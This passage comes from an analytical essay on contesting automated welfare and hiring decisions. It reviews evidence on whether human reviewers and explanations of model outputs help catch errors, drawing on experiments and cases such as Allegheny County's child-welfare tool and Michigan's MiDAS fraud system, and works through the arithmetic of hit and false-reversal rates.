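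The journalists published their analysis in November 2024, and the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. The agency stopped using the model (Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*), and IMY closed the case (IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). The audit contributed to ending the model's use, but only after outsiders had repeated the work and a regulator had intervened. Withdrawing the model does not by itself provide redress to parents it had already flagged.

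Auditors can find people who would never complain. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) examined how the same agency sets the income figure behind benefits such as parental allowance. The audit covered a benefits process, not an AI model. Many applicants confirm old income details that are wrong, and the agency makes only limited checks. The auditors estimated that this causes about 40,000 underpayments a year. Claimants who confirmed the wrong figure themselves have little reason to suspect an error.

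In a representative complaint, an organisation acts for many affected people at once. Article 80 of the GDPR allows people to authorise a non-profit body to complain for them. The Uber case began with such a complaint to the CNIL, so the drivers did not each have to uncover how the company's software worked. The complaint led to the fine of August 2026, but not to compensation.

A duty to reopen similar cases would go further, because one person's successful challenge would also help people who never made one. Suppose a weekly-paid claimant proves that the benefits agency's model mishandles months with five pay days. The agency has wrongly refused 1,200 claimants because of this fault, but only 60 have appealed. Correcting only those 60 decisions would leave 1,140 people unpaid. Under a duty to reopen, the agency would search its records for every weekly-paid claimant refused in such a month,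 decide those claims again and pay any arrears.

Cases involving back pay would be harder to find, since the form does not record which period a payment covers. The agency would have to contact everyone whose income stopped and then jumped, most of whom it refused correctly. A law would therefore have to define what counts as a similar case and how far back the agency must look.

Agencies have reasons to resist such a duty. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems. In one, over an algorithm that set home-care hours in Arkansas, officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider audit or changes to the algorithm. Big Issue reports a more general change at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which no longer routinely suspends benefit claims flagged by its AI tool. The change does not reopen past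 cases, but it protects everyone the tool flags from then on, whether or not they know how to complain.

### Paperwork, staff and the person refused today

An agency could satisfy all these requirements on paper and change nothing. Narayanan (2026) describes this problem in recruitment software in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but a product could treat every group equally and still be useless. As far as he knows, no vendor has let independent auditors check whether its products can predict job performance. In one test, a video-interview tool called Retorio scored the same video much higher after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

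Green would reply that no system should be approved without evidence of validity as well as fairness. A promised hit rate of 50% is useful because a trial can disprove it. The agency should publish the promised rate before the trial, and someone independent should choose the cases, since the agency might pick easy ones. The Swedish model stayed in use for years after an unfavourable audit, so the body that receives the results also needs the power to stop the system.

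That body may lack the staff to use its power well. Pi and colleagues list under-resourced regulators among the reasons why even recognised violations may not lead to change. Green's proposal reduces the burden by making the agency produce the evidence. An approval body doesn't need a statistician to reject an application that includes no trial, but recognising a badly designed trial takes more expertise. The body must also check that its decisions are carried out. In 2017 a court ordered Idaho to replace its formula for disability care budgets, and the state had still not finished when Pi and colleagues wrote, fourteen years into the dispute.

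Audits are also bad at finding rare cases. If 50 of the agency's 100,000 refusals involved back pay from an insolvent employer, a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 60% of the time. Even if one appeared, it might look like a stray error. Green proposes keeping people in charge of decisions that need discretion, but the agency can only do that if it knows in advance which decisions those are, and the income limit looked like a simple rule until the warehouse worker's wages arrived late.

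She also needs money now, which a better model next year will not provide. Green criticises review on request because it burdens someone the decision has already harmed, who may lack the knowledge or means to use it. But his two stages offer her little once she has been refused. Narayanan attributes many harms from automated decisions to the lack of protections such as explanations and appeals. He distinguishes these from audits and impact assessments carried out mainly during design.

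The two approaches are compatible if the approval body makes a working appeals process a condition of using the model. It could require the agency to name a contact on every refusal letter, set a deadline for replies and make emergency payments while an official reviews new evidence. Narayanan notes that organisations resist such protections because staffing them reduces the savings from automation. When the agency justifies the model, it should therefore include the cost of appeals in its estimate of the savings.

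## Whether reviewers catch the model's errors

An appeal helps only the claimants who ask for one. Officials who check refusals before the letters go out could prevent people like the warehouse worker from losing any income, but only if they can tell wrong refusals from right ones.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose officials review all 100,000 of the benefits agency's refusals. With a hit rate (*h*) of 60% and a false-reversal rate (*f*) of 10%, they reverse 12,000 of the 20,000 wrong refusals and 8,000 of the 80,000 right ones. That leaves 8,000 eligible people without benefits and adds 8,000 payments to people who do not qualify, so total errors fall from 20,000 to 16,000.

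If officials reverse 30% of wrong refusals and still reverse 10% of right ones, they correct 6,000 errors and leave 14,000 in place. They also make 8,000 mistaken payments, which brings the total to 22,000 errors, 2,000 more than the model made on its own. These officials still do much better than chance, because they are three times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a right one.

The reviewers increase the total number of errors because right refusals outnumber wrong ones by four to one. Review reduces the total only if the hit rate (*h*) is more than four times the false-reversal rate (*f*), so that 20,000 × *h* is greater than 80,000 × *f*. An official who mistakenly reverses one right refusal in ten has to catch more than 40% of the wrong ones to reduce the total.

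A simple count treats all errors as equally bad, although they harm different people. A claimant who is wrongly refused may lose her home. A mistaken payment costs the public money, and the recipient may later face a demand to repay it. If the agency considers one wrong refusal as bad as *w* mistaken payments, review is worthwhile when *w* × 20,000 × *h* is greater than 80,000 × *f*. With *h* at 30% and *f* at 10%, any *w* above about 1.33 is enough. Officials who increase the total number of errors may therefore still do more good than harm, but the agency should say openly that it has made this judgment.

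The agency cannot work out either rate from the number of overrides. Officials with rates of 60% and 10% reverse 20,000 refusals in total. Officials who picked 20,000 refusals at random would produce the same override figure but leave 32,000 wrong decisions. Telling the two groups apart requires knowing which refusals were wrong, and organisations rarely establish that for real decisions. Researchers have used experiments and, occasionally, a fault in a working system.

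### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals who oversee an AI system stop it from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which had three stages.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. For each task, the researchers then trained two models to predict from personal characteristics who would do well. The discriminatory model used gender and nationality, and the "fair" one did not. The discriminatory models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.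 They were also more accurate, at about 91% or 92% compared with 84.5%, although the researchers did not check these figures on a separate set of applicants.

In the last stage, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 decided without AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a discriminatory one. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants, based on gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. Those with a model also saw its overall grade for each applicant and an explanation that graded each characteristic separately. The researchers told them in advance whether their model took gender and nationality into account.

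The professionals followed the discriminatory models as readily as the fair ones, but did not follow either very often. Even when a model graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

This weak influence still changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. Those with a fair model did not show this tendency, and those with a discriminatory model were biased against women. The discriminatory models also made professionals less likely to choose Italians, while the fair ones did not remove existing nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences about applicants affected their choices just as much with a model as without one.

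The models did not help the professionals choose better either. Bankers without AI picked borrowers who repaid an average of 109 points on a loan of 100. Bankers with AI did about the same, receiving 107 with the fair model and 110 with the discriminatory one. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have received 115 and 120, respectively. In hiring, the applicants the professionals chose completed about 60 sums, compared with 61 and 65 for the applicants the models recommended.

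Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and not automation bias. The professionals ignored much of the advice, but they were no more likely to ignore it when it was discriminatory, so their reluctance did not protect anyone from discrimination. The official summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), could give the impression that they obeyed a biased machine, because it emphasises that overseers were "just as likely" to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

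The professionals in the experiment saw the same six characteristics that the model used and could not call an applicant or ask for a document, so they could not discover that a recommendation was based on a false or incomplete record. Their bonus depended only on how well the chosen applicant performed. Because the discriminatory models were more accurate, anyone who resisted them out of fairness could expect to earn less. Payments were small, averaging €6.00 in hiring and €4.40 in banking, and no rejected applicant could sue. The professionals also chose between two people rather than checking a refusal, so we cannot use the results to estimate how often reviewers at the benefits agency would catch errors. But the results are evidence against the assumption, common in laws on human oversight, that professionals will correct a bias once they are told about it.

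The professionals' own accounts were a poor guide to what they had done. Those given a discriminatory model rated it about as fair as those given a fair model rated theirs. Professionals who said they had relied on their model were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they had not. An agency that surveys its reviewers to find out whether they defer to the model may therefore learn very little.

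In other experiments, people have deferred to AI much more. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), a study of hiring, gave people simulated AI recommendations that favoured candidates of a particular race. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. The gap between 55% and 90% suggests that deference depends heavily on the task and how the advice is presented, so no single figure for automation bias applies to all reviewers.

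### Child-welfare screeners who overrode faulty scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk that authorities would later remove a child from home or that someone would report the family again. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating the calls with the highest risk of removal.

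The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had sometimes displayed scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with those the tool should have produced. If the workers had relied only on the displayed scores, they would have treated all calls with the same displayed score alike.

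Workers apparently recognised families who needed help even when the displayed score understated their risk. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation almost 60% of the time when the true score was higher and about 30% of the time otherwise. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

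Two years later, a new analysis by the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) weakened this conclusion. They could partly predict from other data which scores the fault had changed, so the changes were not random. Families with underestimated scores may have been in greater danger than their correct scores implied, and a worker might have recognized that danger from the phone call without suspecting that the score was wrong. The data still show that workers used information besides the score, but not that they detected the fault.

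The workers took the tool into account. After its introduction, they ordered investigations in 77% of the calls that should have carried its highest-risk flag, up from 65%, and in 49% of the others, down from 61%. They also showed signs of automation bias when the tool wrongly displayed the flag. They seemed more likely to order investigations of these families than of similar ones without a flag, and investigators seemed less likely to find a reason to act. Only 41 calls were wrongly flagged, too few for a firm conclusion.

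The workers also reduced a racial disparity that the tool would have produced on its own. If the county had automatically investigated the highest-scoring calls, it would have investigated 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of other calls, a difference of 15 percentage points. The workers investigated 62% and 53%, a difference of nine points. The difference had also been nine points before the county introduced the tool, so the workers only kept the gap from widening.

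Several features of the hotline may explain these results. Workers listened to the call, which the model could not do, and could look up the family's records in a separate system that still had the missing information. Many of them had also learned to assess calls before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues could not test which of these features mattered most because they were studying past decisions.

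Workers were also well placed to catch this fault, because it changed the inputs for some families but workers could still look up the correct records. It was as if the benefits agency's model had misread a payslip that was in the claimant's file. The Allegheny results do not show whether workers would notice a rule that was wrong for every family, such as one that gave too much weight to past use of public services.

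### Judges and fraud investigators

American judges have had less success when they depart from risk scores. In a 2023 working paper on bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random, which in the benefits agency's terms means a hit rate about equal to the false-reversal rate. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked.

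Defenders of human review can cite this result as evidence that some judges add value. But a law that gives every judge the same power to override also gives it to the 90% who do not add value, and defendants cannot choose their judge.

Overrides can also consistently disadvantage one group. Fogliato and colleagues report that, in a 2019 study by Albright, judges overrode predictions of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. After courts adopted risk scores, jail populations rarely fell as sharply as simulations had suggested, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the scores.

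Judges may also catch errors in one direction and miss them in the other. Maryland officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Bushway's 2012 study of these mistakes found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low. A benefits official might similarly be good at spotting wrong refusals but bad at spotting wrong payments, so an agency that has measured one ability should not assume the other.

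Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it made 40,195 fraud findings without human involvement, and the state later found that about 85% of them were wrong. An earlier review of 22,427 of these automated cases had put the figure at 93%. In another 22,589 cases that involved staff to some degree, 44% of the findings were wrong.

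False accusations made up 85% of the automated cases and 44% of the cases that staff handled, but these figures don't measure the share of errors that staff caught. Suppose the staff's cases had started out as bad as the automated ones, with 85 false accusations in every 100. To bring the share of false accusations down to 44% without dropping any true ones, staff would have had to drop about 73 of the 85, or 86%. But if their cases were stronger from the start, they may have caught hardly any errors. Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the staff contributed. We do know that thousands of people faced false accusations even after some human involvement.

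### Recruiters who searched beyond the list

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports a more favourable result from an analysis of 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for candidates to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has offered them a list of 100 candidates before they search, which they may use or skip.

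Dividing the rate at which women in the database made each list by the rate for men gives a ratio, where 1 means equal treatment and a lower number means women were less likely to make the list. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the system's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. When recruiters searched without looking at the recommendations, it was 0.813. When they looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates, it was 0.854.

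Recruiters improved the balance at both steps. The candidates they chose from the recommended list had a ratio of 0.791, and those they added through their own searches had a ratio of 0.876. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the list influenced the later searches, though they could not tell how.

The recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The vacancies in the two groups may therefore have differed, and the gain of 0.041 over recruiters alone is small enough that such differences could explain it. Kaya and Bogers also inferred many candidates' gender from their first names, although the trends were the same when they used only candidates who had stated their gender.

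The study measured gender balance, and Jobindex does not know whom employers eventually hired. A more balanced list is not necessarily more accurate, although the recruiters' fairer lists received no fewer positive replies from candidates.

Two differences may explain why these results differ from those of the Joint Research Centre, where human oversight did not prevent discrimination. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, so they could not easily favour men or women deliberately, whereas the Joint Research Centre's professionals saw each applicant's gender and nationality. Jobindex's recruiters could also look for people the system had missed, while the professionals in the experiment could only choose between two applicants. An agency that wants fair reviews might therefore hide irrelevant personal details from its officials and let them consider options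 the model did not present.

### What happens when the model is rarely wrong

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before the latest models appeared. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required participants to make a decision rather than create something, such as a text.

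Combining people with the AI tended to improve performance when people were better at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better. This supports Green's doubt about asking staff to correct a model that predicts better than they do.

The meta-analysis partly reflects the past, because the AI systems in those experiments were generally weaker than current ones. But better models do not necessarily make review easier. The table shows what would happen if the agency's model made fewer mistakes, but the agency still refused 100,000 claims and officials still had a hit rate of 60% and a false-reversal rate of 10%.

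| Share of refusals that are wrong | Errors before review | Wrong refusals reversed | Right refusals reversed | Errors after review | False-reversal rate at which review stops reducing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 15% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 3,000 | 9,500 | 11,500 | about 3.2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 600 | 9,900 | 10,300 | about 0.6% |

The officials improve the results of the present model, but they would multiply the errors of the best model by ten. At an error rate of 1%, they would make more than 16 mistaken payments for every eligible person they helped. The agency might accept this if the payments were small, but it could no longer claim that review made its decisions more accurate.

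In practice, officials would probably not keep reversing 10% of right refusals. Fogliato and colleagues note that people rely more on a system when they see that it is accurate. As the model improved, officials would tend to reverse a smaller share of both right and wrong refusals. They would then make fewer mistaken payments but also miss a larger share of the few remaining wrong refusals.

Kaya and Bogers describe a 2022 study in which Dell'Acqua found signs that recruiters were "falling asleep at the wheel" when they worked with good AI. Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced colleagues. A better model may therefore weaken the skill that the agency relies on to correct the model's errors.

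Rare errors also make it harder to measure how well officials catch them. If 20% of refusals are wrong, a sample of 1,000 contains about 200 wrong refusals, enough for a useful estimate of the share that officials catch. If 1% are wrong, the sample contains about ten. If officials reverse six of those, the true share could plausibly be anything from about 30% to more than 80%. At that error rate, the agency would need specialists to investigate about 20,000 refusals to find 200 wrong ones.

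Giving reviewers invented claims, like the fictional threats in the EDPS's X-ray example, would be a cheaper test, but it would show only whether they notice the kinds of error the agency has thought of. An agency that had foreseen the problem with the warehouse worker's back pay, for example, could have changed its form to prevent it.

The newest evidence is limited. The recommender in the Jobindex study matches CVs to vacancies without explaining its choices in prose, and *No Thoughts Just AI* used simulated recommendations. Neither study shows how well officials would catch errors over months of work with a current language model that is right in 99 cases out of 100.

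### The conditions for effective review

Reviewers do best when they have information the model lacks. The hotline workers in Allegheny County heard the caller, and the few judges who outperformed the algorithm seem to have used information it didn't have. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no extra information, and when they departed from the model's advice, they usually gained nothing. An official who sees only the model's inputs has little basis for thinking that his own reading of them is better than the model's result.

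The reviewer also needs time to look for that information and think about it. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on automated advice when tasks were complex or time was short. At Jobindex, the balance improved as recruiters examined candidates more closely. When they used the recommendations, the ratio was 0.734 for candidates they merely saw in a list, 0.783 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted. The recruiters may have had other reasons for contacting more women, but the pattern fits with closer attention making selection fairer.

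The EDPS suggested that officials could record their own judgment before they see the model's output, but Fogliato and colleagues report mixed results from experiments with this method. Holding people accountable for their decisions looks more promising, since they also cite research in which it reduced automation bias.

Feedback is harder to provide than time. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. At the benefits agency, the feedback would also be one-sided. An official who pays someone by mistake may hear about it when auditors check the payment, but one who upholds a wrong refusal hears nothing unless the claimant appeals. He could easily conclude that he should reverse fewer refusals, even if most of his mistakes were upholding wrong ones. The agency could correct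 the imbalance by fully investigating a random sample of upheld refusals and telling each official the results. EU Policy Lab likewise recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

An official who finds an error also needs the authority to act on it. In Allegheny County, the clearest hint of automation bias appeared where workers needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the tool. Requiring approval can prevent careless overrides, but requiring it only for overrides makes it easier to agree with the model. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so a formal power to override may achieve little if managers want the model's result.

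All of this helps only if the official can find the error from the file or a reasonable enquiry. Suppose that in 5,000 of the agency's 20,000 wrong refusals, a document in the file contradicts the model's inputs. Officials reverse 80% of these refusals but only 10% of the other 15,000, where nothing looks wrong. They correct 4,000 of the first group and 1,500 of the second, a hit rate of 27.5%. With a false-reversal rate of 10%, they would add more errors than they corrected.

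Now suppose the agency uses its form to collect the period each payment covers, which makes another 5,000 errors visible. The same officials, with no further training, reverse 8,000 of the 10,000 visible errors and 1,000 of the rest. Their hit rate rises to 45%, and review now reduces the total number of errors.

The agency could also feed the new answers into the model, which might then approve payments to most of those 5,000 claimants without review. That would be better for them, but most of the wrong refusals left for officials to find would be ones that look correct from the file.

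## Whether explanations improve review

When a wrong refusal looks correct from the file, an official needs a reason to call and check. An explanation of the score might provide one by identifying the entry that affected it most. Researchers have run many experiments on explanations, but some did not measure whether people catch errors.

### Understanding, agreement and correction

An experiment can test whether reviewers understand the model, whether they agree with it more often, or whether they reverse more of its wrong decisions and fewer of its right ones. Only the last matters for redress, because a claimant gains nothing from an official who understands the model but still upholds a wrong decision against her.

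Good evidence is scarce in medical imaging. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In the most rigorous, 118 people each received one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts, and their ratings do not show whether they would have caught a wrong diagnosis. In another study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

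Reviewers who agree with a model more often can seem to have better judgment if the model makes no mistakes during the experiment. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anyone who agreed more often scored higher. If the benefits agency tested explanations only on correct refusals, it could measure a fall in the false-reversal rate (*f*) but not the effect on the hit rate (*h*).

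People also become more accurate by agreeing with a model that is much better than they are. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed studies that had credited explanations with improving decisions. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the model's help. The model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people could have improved just by deferring to it more.

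The agency could misread its own results in the same way. Suppose its officials have a hit rate of 60% and a false-reversal rate of 10% when they see only the scores. Explanations make them more inclined to agree with the scores, and the rates fall to 45% and 6%. Total errors drop from 16,000 to 15,800, so the agency can report that explanations made its decisions more accurate. But the number of eligible people left without benefits rises from 8,000 to 11,000.

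### Beer reviews and logic questions

For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews or gave a one- or two-sentence argument for the logic questions.

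On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence figure were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. The difference between these two groups was not significant, and neither of the other tasks showed a significant benefit from explanations.

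These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation instead improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the model less after seeing it make obvious errors.

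The logic questions are relevant to written reasons from language models because a current model can write a plausible case for any refusal, right or wrong. Participants read similar arguments, although a person wrote them. The researchers could find no automated method that produced reasonable ones, so one of them adapted explanations from a test-preparation book and wrote a supporting argument for each wrong option. When the model recommended a wrong option, participants read a competent case for it. If officials respond as the participants did, fluent reasons will make them miss more errors. Officials may take more care over decisions about a person's income than participants took over 20 puzzles, but they may also have less time per decision.

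Bansal and colleagues also tried showing reasons for the model's second-best answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed less often with the recommendations it was unsure of, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer does not tell people which one is right. Still, on the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw an expert-written version of these explanations called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. An agency that chose its explanations by surveying staff might therefore pay for ones that staff find useful but that do not make their decisions more accurate.

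### Seeing a bias and correcting it

Professionals might do better, especially if the explanation clearly shows a fault. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with hospital clinicians in 13 American states, in a study published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. The clinicians read patient descriptions and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

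Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4% above the baseline when clinicians saw standard predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% when they saw biased predictions, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. The explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians therefore had good reason to distrust the biased predictions, but their accuracy still fell.

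An online experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter in 2022 may help to explain why. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, reports that a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants identify the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. He concludes that recognising bad advice and correcting it are separate skills. The Joint Research Centre's professionals likewise failed to correct a bias they had been told about. At the benefits agency, an official may see that address changes raised a claimant's score, disapprove, and still not know whether the claimant's income is below the limit.

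Feedback on past decisions worked better than explanation in the 2022 experiment. Participants who received it became better at identifying the bias and at making decisions. Walter considers feedback promising where the algorithm, the task, the way the data are generated and the decision-maker stay the same. A benefits agency with high staff turnover, or one that updates its model every few months, would not meet those conditions.

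### When checking costs less than starting again

The most favourable results come from experiments with mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against the ease of accepting it. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, they have little reason to engage with it. The researchers think this explains some of the earlier disappointing results, because following a written argument can be as much work as answering the question.

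Across five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI recommended one of four exits from a maze. Its accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a highlighted route to the recommended exit. If the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no clear difference. In mazes of 50 by 50, which take much longer to solve, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong recommendations and were more accurate overall. A list of written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, but when the researchers turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong recommendations. People also accepted fewer wrong recommendations when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

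These results show that deference is not inevitable, but the maze made errors unusually easy to verify. Every wrong recommendation had a visible flaw that participants could recognise without outside information. The warehouse worker's file has no such flaw, so the official has to ring her to find out why her income was irregular.

The explanation can still save him time by showing him what to ask about. The maze results also suggest displaying the evidence next to the explanation, such as the payslip beside the income figure, so that any mismatch is as easy to see as a route through a wall.

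Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. The EDPS's suggestion that officials record their own judgment first serves this purpose. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study by Buçinca and others of "cognitive forcing functions", such as making users wait before the explanation appears. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones, and they performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

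For the agency, that would mean higher hit and false-reversal rates. If forcing officials to think first raised the hit rate from 45% back to 60% and the false-reversal rate from 6% back to 10%, 3,000 more eligible people would receive benefits, and the agency would make 3,200 more mistaken payments. That would be worthwhile if the agency considers a wrong refusal even slightly worse than a mistaken payment, but overall accuracy would not improve.

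### Faithful, plausible and self-serving explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model did, and plausible if it seems right to the reader. In Jabbour's study, the explanation highlighting bone density was faithful, because the biased model did use bone density, but it did not lead clinicians to the right diagnosis. A faithful explanation also cannot show whether the record is correct.

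A plausible but false explanation is more dangerous, because it gives the reader no cause for suspicion. A language model's fluent but invented reasons are one example. Feature attributions can also mislead without anyone intending it. LIME's simple formula, *g*, may be a poor match for the model, p̂. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, measure the mismatch by averaging the squared gap between the two over records similar to the claimant's:

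LF = E[(g(x) − p̂(x))²]

If the gap is large, the formula may indicate that higher income lowers a claimant's score when it raises the score in the model. An official who sees only the weights cannot tell how large the gap is.

A deployer can also mislead people by choosing which true explanation to give. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience. It would also have accepted him if he were white. If the employer mentions only the experience, Kenji will probably try to get more of it instead of complaining about discrimination. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this selection.

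Requiring the employer to disclose every relevant counterfactual would be difficult. A model might accept a white man but reject an applicant who differs from him only in race and another who differs from him only in sex. Someone checking for discrimination therefore has to test combinations of characteristics. If each characteristic has just one alternative, three characteristics produce seven combinations and ten produce 1,023.

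The employer's interests conflict with the applicant's, and the employer controls what the applicant sees. Freiesleben and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on this problem by Bordt and others, "Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts". Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence and mediate when the two sides want different outcomes.

A similar conflict can arise inside the benefits agency. Every override takes staff time, and a low override rate makes the model look reliable. If two explanation methods are technically defensible, managers may prefer the one that leads officials to agree with the model more often. The agency should therefore let someone independent choose the method, based on how each one changes the hit rate and false-reversal rate in cases where the right answer is known.

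### Starting a review and changing the result

Even an honest explanation may prove less than it seems to. Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for the information a person uses to challenge a decision. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that the organisation should look again, and the overturn standard if it is enough to change the decision. They use the lower, triggering standard to define contestability, and consider only fully automated decisions.

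A counterfactual can meet the triggering standard, for example if Kenji learns from it that he would have got the job had he been white. Counterfactuals work less well for errors in the record. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. She could discover the error from a counterfactual about that ratio, but the bank might send her one about something else. Huang and Grote point out that showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be simpler and more reliable.

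Freiesleben and colleagues use a formal argument to show why common explanations rarely justify changing a decision. In the benefits agency's terms, a claim should fail if the probability that the claimant does not qualify, given her true record *x*, is above the threshold *τ*:

p(x) > τ

The agency does not know the true probability and cannot be certain of the true record. It refuses the claim if its model's estimate from the recorded data, p̂(x̃), is above *τ*. To overturn a refusal on this ground, the claimant has to show that the two calculations fall on different sides of the threshold in her case.

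Suppose a counterfactual shows that the warehouse worker's claim would have succeeded with two address changes instead of three, and everyone agrees that one move should make no difference. The model must then be wrong about one version of her claim, but the mistake could be approving the version with two moves. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for conditions that almost always lead to the same result. Such explanations can reveal an error somewhere among similar cases. Most models make errors somewhere, so this is weak evidence that a particular refusal is wrong.

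They identify three kinds of evidence that can do more. One is proof that the data are false. If the warehouse worker showed that she had moved only once, and the agency reran the model with the corrected record, her score would fall from 0.55 to 0.45. Under its own rule, the agency would then have to pay her.

Another is evidence that the model never considered, such as the administrator's letter. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that additional evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it as well as possible. Officials often don't, so the proof is a good argument for letting claimants submit letters, but it doesn't guarantee that officials will weigh them correctly.

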